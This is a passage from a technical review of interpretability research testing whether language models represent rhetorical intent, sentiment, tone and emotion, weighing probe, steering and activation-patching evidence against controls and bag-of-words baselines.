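The top-ranked Reddit passages suggest what each probe had learned. Those ranked highest on the Reddit direction were mostly long arguments built around questions. The top one was a paragraph on human vanity in which the writer asks "Who but us cares?" and then compares our architecture with spiders' webs. Those ranked highest on the Twitter direction were mostly short outbursts. The top one, a passage of legal advice that ends with a joke beginning "What?", ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The third, a two-sentence reply in which the writer opens with "Wait, what?" and defends the height of Estonia's hills, ranked 237th on the Reddit direction.

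A small calculation shows how both probes can succeed. Suppose that of 100 rhetorical questions, 60 belong to a long argument, 60 contain a short outburst, and 20 have both features. Of 100 informational questions, 10 belong to a long argument and a different 10 contain an outburst. A probe that detects only long arguments would have an AUROC of 0.75, and so would a probe that detects only outbursts. Each would flag 70 questions, but both would flag only 20 of the 120 that either flags, an overlap of 0.17. Both probes work on any collection where rhetorical questions tend to have both features, without needing to detect that the writer isn't asking for information.

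The low overlap is not conclusive alone, since two noisy measurements of a single property would also disagree about the extremes. Even on the same collection, the difference-of-means probe and the trained probes overlapped by only about 0.25 at the top. The passages are stronger evidence, though there are few of them. Yao and colleagues also found that the top 1% of Reddit passages averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. Both figures are far above the collection's average of 58.5, so length may be a cue for both probes. A baseline that used only length or word counts would help settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

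### Steering

Steering adds a scaled direction α**v** to each hidden state **h** to test whether the model uses the information a probe can read. Any large enough addition will change the model's output, so the direction's effect should be compared with the effects of random directions of equal size. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, their reasoning directions scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported *p*-value of 0.286 equals (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), so five of the random directions did at least as well.

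Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, got a clearer result for behaviours such as flattering the user and refusing requests, using four post-trained models and questions with two possible answers. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. Three kinds of control had almost no effect: random directions of the same size, random directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, and directions built from the same examples with some of the labels flipped at random. The effect therefore depended on the direction used, not only on its size.

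Steering had side effects. Raj had chosen settings that largely preserved performance on three standard benchmarks, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still fell by about 10 points on average. When the models wrote freely, a judge model's scores for flattery rose and fell with the direction of steering, as intended. However, its scores for hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08, on a scale of 0 to 4, whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. Perhaps steering in either direction simply made the models less accurate.

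A failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a representation is absent, because steering can fail for other reasons. Even when it works on average, it can fail on individual texts. Braun studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of an assistant, and found that steering was reliable for only some of them and had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. It worked better where individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and where the two groups of examples were far apart relative to their spread. Braun suggests that a single direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Steering may also alter other properties that share the direction, or produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, found no relationship across 50 behaviours between the distance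 separating the groups and the success of steering. It didn't divide that distance by the spread, which may explain why its result differs from Braun's.

Yao and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B along their Twitter direction and had it write follow-up questions to 400 tweets. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical), and strong steering at some layers raised the average to around 7. They take this as evidence that the direction captures rhetorical intent, but they didn't compare it with random directions. They also told GPT-5.1 to count tag questions and a persuasive tone as rhetorical, so the scores would have risen even if steering only made Qwen3-32B add "isn't it?"

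### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one the model produced on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For Rosa's remark, researchers would run the ironic version and save its hidden states. They would then run the sincere version, replace one hidden state with its saved counterpart, and check whether the model now predicts that she will sigh instead of smile. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the difference between the two versions affects the prediction.

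Let Δ be the log-probability of "She sighed" minus that of "She smiled". A common measure, given in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

share restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_sincere) / (Δ_ironic − Δ_sincere)

If Δ is 3 for the ironic version, −1 for the sincere version and 2 after patching, the patch has restored (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the difference.

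Copying a state from the ironic run into the sincere one tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the ironic reading, while copying from the sincere run into the ironic one tests whether the state being replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the model records the irony in two places, replacing either record may change nothing, although copying either into the sincere run could produce the ironic reading. They also warn that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt contained "she said bitterly", the patch might be moving information about the word "bitterly".

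Patching also needs controls. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a copied state corrected 57.1% of a model's wrong yes-or-no answers, but a state copied from a randomly chosen question corrected 31.0%, so more than half of the apparent success didn't depend on relevant information.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) combined probing with patching on questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Probes detected whether such an unstated requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied a hidden state from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that didn't. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but lowered them by about 7% in GPT-OSS-20B.

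Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B has the information but doesn't use it. Their results fit that conclusion, but they patched only one token at one layer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that such a patch may have little effect. In their tests on verb tense and translation, replacing a state at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. Steering worked, but only with vectors 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of run. Vectors that large can produce the right answer without recreating the model's normal state.

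Shih and colleagues also give a successful example, using models they trained to write down the result after each of a series of moves. They changed the hidden state behind one recorded result without changing the visible text. The models applied the next move to the changed result 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. If the next move was different, the answer changed to match.

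A similar experiment on emotion could change a model's representation of a customer from annoyed to pleased with a shop. A pleased customer should thank the assistant for a voucher but be sorry to hear that the shop is closing. If the edit only makes cheerful words more likely, the model will make her sound cheerful about the closure too.

### The right speaker

A hidden state could pass all these tests and still encode only that there is anger somewhere in the text. After "Ana shouted at Ben, who stayed calm", a model should predict angrier words from Ana than from Ben. Swapping the names keeps the same words but makes Ben the angry one, so a probe for Ana's anger has to track who did what. Editing the hidden state to make Ana calmer should also soften what she says next, and Ben's lines should change only in reaction to hers. If both become calmer at once, the edit has probably changed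 the mood of the whole scene.

### People use surface cues too

It would be unfair to require a representation to be independent of wording, since human readers of a stranger's post have little else to go on. In Yao and colleagues' study, the post ranked second by the Twitter direction asks "so why would they even try and be granted legal visitation", and later calls the request "ridiculous". The annotators labelled the question informational, and the researchers attribute its high rank to its surface form. But many readers would hear scorn in "even", and they might be right, since the writer may have been scornful and still wanted an answer.

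A single category may cover several distinct uses. If people use rhetorical questions both to organise an argument and to express disbelief, a model that represents these uses separately could reflect a real distinction in the language. Finding several directions in the model would then count only against the claim that it has one general representation of rhetorical intent.

The difference between a surface cue and a representation is better seen as one of degree. At one extreme, a hidden state responds to the word "even" wherever it appears. A more developed state combines "even" with the rest of the post, so context can outweigh the word. A state that also tracked who was scornful, and changed the model's predictions of what that person would do next, would do much of what a human reader does. The most informative texts are those in which the usual cue doesn't match the speaker's intent,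 such as a sincere question that contains "even" or a scornful one in neutral words.

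## Sentiment and tone

Product reviews provided an early sign that predicting text can teach a model about attitudes. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The network processed each review one byte at a time (roughly one letter in English), and its only task was to predict the next byte. Its hidden state had 4,096 numbers, called units.

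The researchers then fitted a classifier to the hidden state at the end of each text, with a penalty that favours using few units, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on this unit's value correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. One sample at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", while one at −1 described a blank package with no barcode as "A waste of time and money." All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training text. The researchers suggest that the network learned sentiment because knowing the sentiment helps predict the rest of a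 review, which fits Andreas's argument.

The accuracy figures don't show that the unit tracks anything beyond phrasing. On the same IMDB reviews, a classifier that used only sequences of up to three words scored 91.87%. On Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using sequences of up to five words scored 95.64%, slightly better than the network's full hidden state at 95.22%. The network did have the advantage of needing few labels. On single sentences from film reviews, it matched some older systems trained on thousands of labelled examples after seeing a few dozen or fewer.

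Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the sentiment unit was. When they deleted it and retrained the classifier on the remaining units, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The network therefore held much the same information in its other units.

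Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. Averaging the hidden states over the whole sentence removed the problem, so the hidden states did carry information from the earlier words, but the final state gave far too much weight to the last one. A person who read a scathing sentence followed by "Wonderful" would probably take it as sarcasm.

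### A sentiment direction in transformers

Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to learn the exact sentiment of a review. Later models trained on much broader text still have a similar feature. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. Both are base models, so whatever they represent comes from pretraining.

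"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in a model's hidden states. The states were recorded at the adjective in template reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". The methods included a difference of means, a logistic probe, and k-means, which sorted the states into two groups without using labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and close to zero with a random direction. The k-means direction also separated pleasant from unpleasant words in ordinary web text, and a direction from a larger model did the same in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

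Early layers mostly reflect the word itself, and later layers add context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and "like" positive, but all three change sign after a few layers. Across 27 such examples, the negated word's score along the k-means direction changed sign 96% of the time. A bag-of-words classifier couldn't do this, though one that also counted phrases such as "don't like" could.

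For a causal test, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment score between two runs of the model. If **v** is the sentiment direction, with length 1, and **h**_other is the hidden state from a text of the opposite sentiment, the new state is

**h**′ = **h** + [(**h**_other − **h**)·**v**] **v**

and everything at right angles to **v** stays as it was. The most effective direction came from a method that searches for the **v** whose swap changes the model's answer most. On the template reviews, this swap reversed the answer every time. On phrases from SST, which played no part in the search, it reversed 53.5% of Pythia-1.4b's answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. On average, it moved the model's preference 47% of the way to the opposite one, which left the model almost undecided. The k-means and logistic directions reversed only 14.8% and 16.8%, so the simplest ways of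 finding the direction capture much less of what the model uses on real reviews.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction from Pythia-2.8b at every token and layer. On SST sentences that the model had classified correctly, this lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), the published version of the study, reports a fall to 57% on full IMDB reviews and similar findings in three more model families. The size of the effect varies considerably between models. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a direction from short stories about different emotions. Removing it lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B.

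However, random directions may be too easy a comparison. Hidden states have large components along some directions and tiny ones along most others, so removing a meaningful direction usually disturbs the model more than removing a random one. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured this effect in two small post-trained Qwen models, using a set of emotion directions that overlaps heavily with sentiment. Removing the whole set lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points, while removing random sets with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion directions also disturbed the hidden states more than removing the random sets did, by a factor of 6 in one model and 23 in the other.

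When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down until the disturbances matched, the extra loss shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 points, and on SST it was no longer statistically significant. The scaling left most of the emotion component in place, so these figures probably understate its role. Tigges and colleagues didn't match the disturbances, so part of their 38-point loss may have nothing to do with sentiment. Their swaps on the template reviews are better evidence, because general damage would make a model's answers unreliable but wouldn't consistently reverse them.

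### Sentiment stored at commas

These models store much of their sentiment information at words and punctuation that are neutral on their own. Tigges and colleagues showed this with stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends "Jack feels very", and the model has to complete it with "excited" or "nervous".

A transformer uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one experiment, the information that attention would pick up was replaced with information from a story in which Jack's preference was reversed. Replacing it at every token reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Replacing it only at the phrases about parties reduced that preference by 38%, and replacing it only at the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, so about half of the effect passed through the punctuation.

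The punctuation mattered more when more text followed each preference. With no extra text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. With 22 extra tokens about hats and bicycles, it had 1.15 times the effect.

The result was similar on real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced Pythia-2.8b's accuracy on SST from 100% to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it at every position. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with an average one reduced accuracy by 19 points, only slightly more, so most of the information the model used from the commas lay along the sentiment direction.

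A comma means the same thing in a rave review as in a complaint, so the model must have computed its internal state at the comma from the preceding words. This rules out a simple lookup of each word's sentiment. However, that state could equally store a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant phrases or the writer's opinion.

### Attitude or vocabulary

A review's sentiment usually reflects the reviewer's purpose, because people mostly write reviews to recommend things or warn others off them. Andreas therefore counts the sentiment unit as a representation of communicative intent, specifically the intention to express an attitude towards a product. But sentiment is also closely related to the review's vocabulary, and the reviewer's purpose and vocabulary rarely conflict, so a model can usually rely on either.

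In other kinds of text, the emotional tone of the words differs more often from the writer's attitude. Tigges and colleagues illustrate their sentiment direction with passages that mention cancer, migraine and recovery from illness. A nurse who writes that bright light can give you a migraine isn't expressing hostility, so a direction that responds to "migraine" is tracking how unpleasant the subject is. Conversely, Donnelly and Roegiest found that their classifiers failed on sentences with less obvious sentiment. One such sentence compares a film to the work of several famous writers and directors put through a blender, which clearly expresses an opinion, though no single word shows it.

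Tigges and colleagues doubted that the sentiment direction they found was universal. It may instead be what several narrower directions have in common, such as one for the quality of films and another for people's moods.

*The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (Gagne and Dayan, 2023) provides somewhat better evidence that models track the sentiment a writer is heading toward. Gagne and Dayan ran 2 million Reddit sentences through GPT-2 and trained small models to predict, from the hidden state at each token, how positive the whole sentence would be. Other language models scored the complete sentences. The small models predicted a range of possible scores, and for common openings such as "Thank you" this range closely matched the scores of the sentences people had written. The prediction often reversed at the word "but", before any word expressing the new sentiment had appeared.

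GPT-2's hidden states contain information about an attitude the writer hasn't yet put into words. Much of the same information would be in a record of how sentences that begin "I'd love to chat, but" usually continue, and Gagne and Dayan didn't compare their predictors with such a record.

### Tone as something separate

Studying tone apart from sentiment requires texts that share an attitude and a subject but differ in manner. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, built such a dataset from 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o described each event eight ways, either in one of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) or for one of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). It wrote a positive and a negative version of each description,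 for a total of 3,536 texts.

In the negative formal text about the restaurant, the change "was inadequately communicated, resulting in unnecessary delays for the patrons". The casual version begins, "We got a confusing message about the time change". Both express the same sentiment about the same event, but the casual version also changes the point of view to a customer's.

Du and colleagues tested post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each event *s* and each tone or audience *u*, they subtracted the hidden state for the negative text from the one for the positive text:

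**Δ**_{s,u} = **h**(x⁺_{s,u}) − **h**(x⁻_{s,u})

They added up these differences over 155 training events and scaled the total to length 1, which gives a shared sentiment direction **B**. Removing the part of each difference that lies along **B** leaves a residual:

**R**_{s,u} = **Δ**_{s,u} − (**Δ**_{s,u}·**B**)**B**

On 33 new events, the average sentiment difference aligned closely with **B**, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953–0.975 depending on the model and on how the researchers summarised each text. But **B** accounted for little of the individual differences, which kept 0.833–0.909 of their length after it was removed.

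A high cosine and a large residual can occur together because the cosine compares averages, while the residual is measured on single cases. Suppose each difference has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along **B** and a component of 0.87 in a direction specific to its event. Removing the component along **B** leaves 87% of the length. In an average over 33 events, the component along **B** is still 0.5, but the others point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, shrinking to about 0.87/√33 = 0.15. The cosine between the average and **B** is then 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.15²), or about 0.96. Figures like those in the study could therefore arise even if tone had no effect, so the large residual does not measure how much tone matters.

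In a further test, Du and colleagues averaged the training residuals for each tone and checked whether a residual from a new event was closest to the average for its own tone. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of shuffled-label results by 11–36 percentage points for tone and by 5–33 points for audience. The difference between good and bad news therefore takes a somewhat different form in each tone.

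Vocabulary could explain this too. A formal writer might contrast "adequately communicated" with "inadequately communicated", while a casual one might contrast "clear" with "confusing". Subtracting one hidden state from the other would leave traces of those words, and the traces would differ between tones. Du and colleagues don't report a bag-of-words baseline. Removing a few dimensions from the residuals did weaken the tone and audience patterns far more than removing random ones. But they did this to saved hidden states, so the result doesn't show that the models use the information.

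### Steering the tone

Du and colleagues tested behaviour in the steering experiment. They asked Llama to describe an event and its good or bad outcome in one tone, and added a direction for a different tone, the target, as it wrote. GPT-4o compared each steered text with four alternatives: Llama's unsteered text, and texts steered in a random direction, towards a wrong tone or towards the opposite tone. In 608 blind comparisons, GPT-4o judged the text steered towards the target tone to be the better match 92.8% of the time. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, preferred that text 93.6% of the time. The steered texts kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases (98.7%).

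Steering worked least well at making enthusiastic text restrained. Steering towards restraint beat steering towards a wrong tone in only 22 of 32 comparisons, so the judge may have had difficulty distinguishing restraint from another tone.

These results show that Llama's tone can change while its sentiment stays the same. They don't show that tone alters how Llama represents sentiment, because the steering directions didn't come from the residuals. To get the casual direction, for example, Du and colleagues compared casual texts with the average of all four tones, pooled the positive and negative versions, and removed any component along **B**. The resulting direction captures what casual texts have in common whether the news is good or bad.

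The added vector was also very large, about 78% as long as the hidden state itself. Its length was 50 times the typical size of a single number in the hidden state. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so its length is √4,096 = 64 times that typical size. The random vectors were equally long, so size alone can't explain the result, but like the large vectors in Shih and colleagues' tests, this one may not recreate the model's normal state.

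The casual–formal direction also worked on human-written text. One person wrote 20 pairs of formal and casual sentences about events outside the training set, and the direction ordered 18 correctly, compared with about 10 for random directions.

Du and colleagues steered 20 texts for specialists towards an audience of children. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the steered text more child-friendly than unsteered text in 18 cases and than randomly steered text in 19, and none of the outcomes changed. However, five of the 20 texts contained formatting or other surface errors. In a pilot, the researchers had also tried decision-makers as an audience, but GPT-4o kept adding risks, priorities and next steps, so they replaced decision-makers with peers. This kept the events constant but removed a case in which the reader affects the writer's aim as well as the wording.

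The study used post-trained models, so it can't show that pretraining produced the tone directions. It tested steering only on Llama. GPT-4o wrote all the text except the 40 human sentences, and its casual complaints may be more uniform than people's.

A more basic limit is that the study defines tone by wording. GPT-4o's instructions describe formal tone as polished, professional and precise wording, and restrained tone as understated and measured wording. A direction that captures these may represent only style, not the writer's attitude. The dataset gives a restrained complaint the same label whether the writer is mildly annoyed or is furious but choosing every word with care.

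## Whether models register an emotional situation or only emotion words

People often convey an emotion by describing events, without using emotion words. "I'm devastated" names a feeling. "She still lays the table for two" doesn't, but a reader who knows that the woman's husband has died will recognise grief in it. A model that represents grief should respond to both sentences, while one that represents only emotion words should miss the grief in the second.

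### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed study of emotion in a single model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The researchers looked in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's own post-trained assistant, for a direction, or "emotion vector", for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

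They first had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If **μ**_e is the average for one emotion's 1,200 stories and **μ** is the average across all the emotions, the emotion's vector is

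**v**_e = **μ**_e − **μ**

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being short fiction. Since the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, differences in topic should largely cancel too.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions **p**₁, **p**₂, … along which those hidden states varied most. They kept enough of these directions to account for half of the variation, then removed them from each emotion vector:

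**v**′_e = **v**_e − Σ_k (**v**_e·**p**_k) **p**_k

Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The stories don't simply repeat the emotion's name. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated a new set with the same prompt, and none of the 300 stories checked contained the name of its own emotion. But when Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which tokens the "sad" vector directly makes more likely, the top ones included related words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

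### How much of the geometry comes from vocabulary

Sofroniew and colleagues examined how the 171 vectors are arranged using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors differ most. The first component accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For 45 of the emotions, which people had rated in an older study, positions on the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with rated arousal at r = 0.66, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

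The researchers did not find this particularly surprising. They expected that a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to just the emotion words.

Hollowell tested whether Gemma-2-27B, a base model from Google, registers an emotional situation or only emotion words. Before its first layer, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which is the same in every context. Averaging the embeddings in a story gives a kind of bag-of-words summary that ignores word order. Vectors built from these averages had correlations of 0.48 with human ratings of valence and 0.18 with arousal, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 for vectors from two-thirds of the way through the model. The embedding vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

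Vocabulary therefore explains much of the geometry, especially for valence. The low figure for arousal may exaggerate how much the layers add, because it measures arousal only along the second component. In Gemma's early layers, arousal often aligned better with other components. Either way, a sensible arrangement of emotions is weak evidence that a model can recognise an emotion the text doesn't name.

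### Changing the situation but not the words

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user says that their dog passed away that morning after fourteen years and that they don't know what to do with his things. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. But some prompts contain obvious clues: the one for anger ends with "I want to scream", and the one for guilt with "I feel terrible". The researchers also measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, so the measurements may partly reflect the tone of the upcoming reply. The "loving" vector responded to all 12 prompts, probably because Claude was about to write something caring.

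A stricter test changes only a number. In one version, a user says they just took 1000 mg of Tylenol (a common painkiller), feel great and have no pain, and asks for help getting more. In the other, the dose is 8000 mg, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector activates more strongly for the higher dose, and the difference is sharpest at the colon before the reply.

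A lexicon, a fixed list of words with emotional scores, would rate both versions as equally cheerful. Neither the digit 8 nor the amount 8000 mg is frightening by itself (8000 mg of water is less than two teaspoons), so the later layers seem to have combined the number with the drug. The result may be closer to danger than to fear, since the user is delighted.

In another test, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers differ between the two versions at "hard" and "good" but very little during the description of the party. The late layers keep some of the difference during the description, and it becomes pronounced at the colon before the reply. This is a surface-matched pair, since the text is the same where the researchers measured it. Unlike the dose test, however, this one uses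 words that are themselves positive and negative, so the model could be carrying a sentiment score forward, much as the models that Tigges and colleagues studied stored sentiment at commas.

Negation shows a similar pattern across layers. At the emotion word, early layers respond about equally whether the text says that someone feels the emotion or doesn't. By the late layers, the response is near zero when the emotion is negated but still strong when it isn't. Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern for sentiment. As before, a model could produce this pattern by having learned phrases such as "not happy".

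### Steering what Claude prefers

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which makes 4,032 pairs if order counts. From the choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as is done for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

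The researchers then measured how strongly each emotion vector activated when they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the ratings at r = 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at r = −0.74.

To test causation, the researchers split the activities in half and added an emotion vector to the hidden states only where the text described activities from one half. The added vector was half as long as a typical hidden state. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over an alternative half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the vector's original correlation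 with Claude's preferences (r = 0.85).

All 35 vectors had the same relative strength, so strength can't explain why some raised the ratings and others lowered them. But valence might explain most of the result, since bliss is pleasant and hostility isn't. A test for more specific emotions would compare pairs such as grief and fear, which are both unpleasant but should affect different choices. The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude represents emotional situations or only emotion words, because adding the "blissful" vector may have much the same effect as inserting "delightful" into the description.

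### Vignettes with the emotion words removed

Keeman (2026) tested the distinction more directly in *Whether, Not Which*. One of his vignettes describes a kitchen table set for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photo and a small urn are opposite a woman's seat. Nobody in the scene names a feeling.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 such vignettes and 96 neutral texts on the same topics. The vignettes cover eight emotions: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, with four vignettes per kind. Grief, for example, comes from bereavement, the destruction of a career or the end of a relationship. For comparison, Keeman used 80 texts containing phrases such as "I was devastated" from an existing collection.

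Keeman tested base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompt asked the model to name the emotion, and the probes used the hidden state at the colon just before the answer. Two worked examples containing emotion words came before each text. Removing these examples made almost no difference in the one model where he tried it.

Probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral texts with an AUROC of 1.000 (0.999 by one count for one model), and reached this level within the first 9–38% of each model's layers. Probes that identified which of the eight emotions a text conveyed scored 0.999–1.000 on the texts with emotion words and 0.933–0.989 on the vignettes. This drop of about 1–7% was largest in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models don't need emotion words to detect whether a text is emotional, but rely partly on them to identify the emotion.

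Comparing how well models detect emotion with how well they identify which emotion it is isn't quite fair, because choosing among eight emotions would be harder even if models handled both tasks in the same way. The texts with and without emotion words also differ in source and style. The crowdsourced texts are ordinary people's accounts of events, while one psychologist wrote all the vignettes. The drop may therefore not come entirely from the missing words.

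A more serious problem is that the probes may have relied on topic. Keeman trained the eight-emotion probes on a random four-fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest, so a test vignette about bereavement usually had other bereavement vignettes in the training set. A probe could learn that bereavement goes with grief without detecting anything in common between bereavement and a ruined career. Keeman also tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resembled each other across topics, for eight emotions in six models. None of the 48 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With so few vignettes, the test would probably have missed differences as small as those he observed, so it remains unclear whether the probes relied on topic.

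Probes also transferred between the two sets. Probes trained on texts with emotion words identified the emotion in vignettes with an AUROC of 0.81–0.94, and those trained on vignettes scored 0.92–0.96 on texts with emotion words. Transfer is stronger evidence than testing within one set because the two sets have different writers and formats.

### What the patch transferred

Keeman used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. He copied a hidden state from a text with emotion words into a run on a vignette and checked the model's answer. The patch succeeded in 6 or 7 of 8 pairs, depending on the model, when the text and vignette conveyed the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when they conveyed different emotions, such as a rage text and a grief vignette.

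Keeman takes this to mean that the patch transferred a general signal that something emotionally significant was happening, which helped the model identify the vignette's own emotion. However, he describes a successful patch as one that shifts the answer towards the emotion of the text that supplied the hidden state. If that is what he measured, a patch from a rage text made the model more likely to answer "rage" for a vignette about grief, so it transferred the specific emotion. His interpretation would require the answer to shift towards grief.

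Copying a hidden state from a neutral text would help decide between these readings. If the answers improved just as much, the patch would not be carrying emotional significance. Keeman does not report that control and acknowledges that eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Another experiment suggests that models use emotion words as a shortcut. In the post-trained version of the smallest model, disabling the attention part of layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. In the larger models, disabling any single layer reduced accuracy much less.

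### Telling words

A classifier could recognise the vignette as emotional from the word "urn" alone. It is not an emotion word, but urns rarely appear on kitchen tables in neutral stories. Keeman's baseline could not have detected this clue because it was a preset lexicon, with 20–25 words for each of six emotions and about 35 words each for positive and negative feeling. The probe, however, learned from the vignettes themselves. A fair baseline would be a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same texts.

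*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a baseline can achieve. The study used 4,000 descriptions of situations that people wrote for ten emotions. Some name the feeling ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion") and others don't ("Someone broke my window with a soccer ball"). A trained word-frequency classifier identified the emotion in 54.6% of new descriptions, and the best probe on a post-trained Llama model identified it in 63.6%. Guessing would give 10%, so words alone achieved about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over chance.

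The remaining nine points are too large to be chance, but they may not come from understanding the situation. The word classifier learned what words suggest from a few thousand short texts, while Llama had already learned from a huge collection of text that "hyena" is a lot like "mountain lion". Some of the probe's advantage could come from Llama's better knowledge of word meanings.

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a probe selected the Llama features that responded most to boredom, excitement and confusion. Features are components that a separate program extracts from a model's hidden states. The selected features had more to do with the scenes typical of these emotions than with the emotions themselves. The boredom feature made words such as "waiting" and "patience" more likely, the excitement feature did the same for "festival" and "concert", and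 the confusion feature for "street" and "sidewalk".

In partial reply, Keeman wrote 24 vivid neutral narratives about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, similar to the original vignettes in length, sentence structure and sensory detail. A probe trained on the original vignettes gave these narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. None scored above 0.5, so the probe was not simply detecting rich description.

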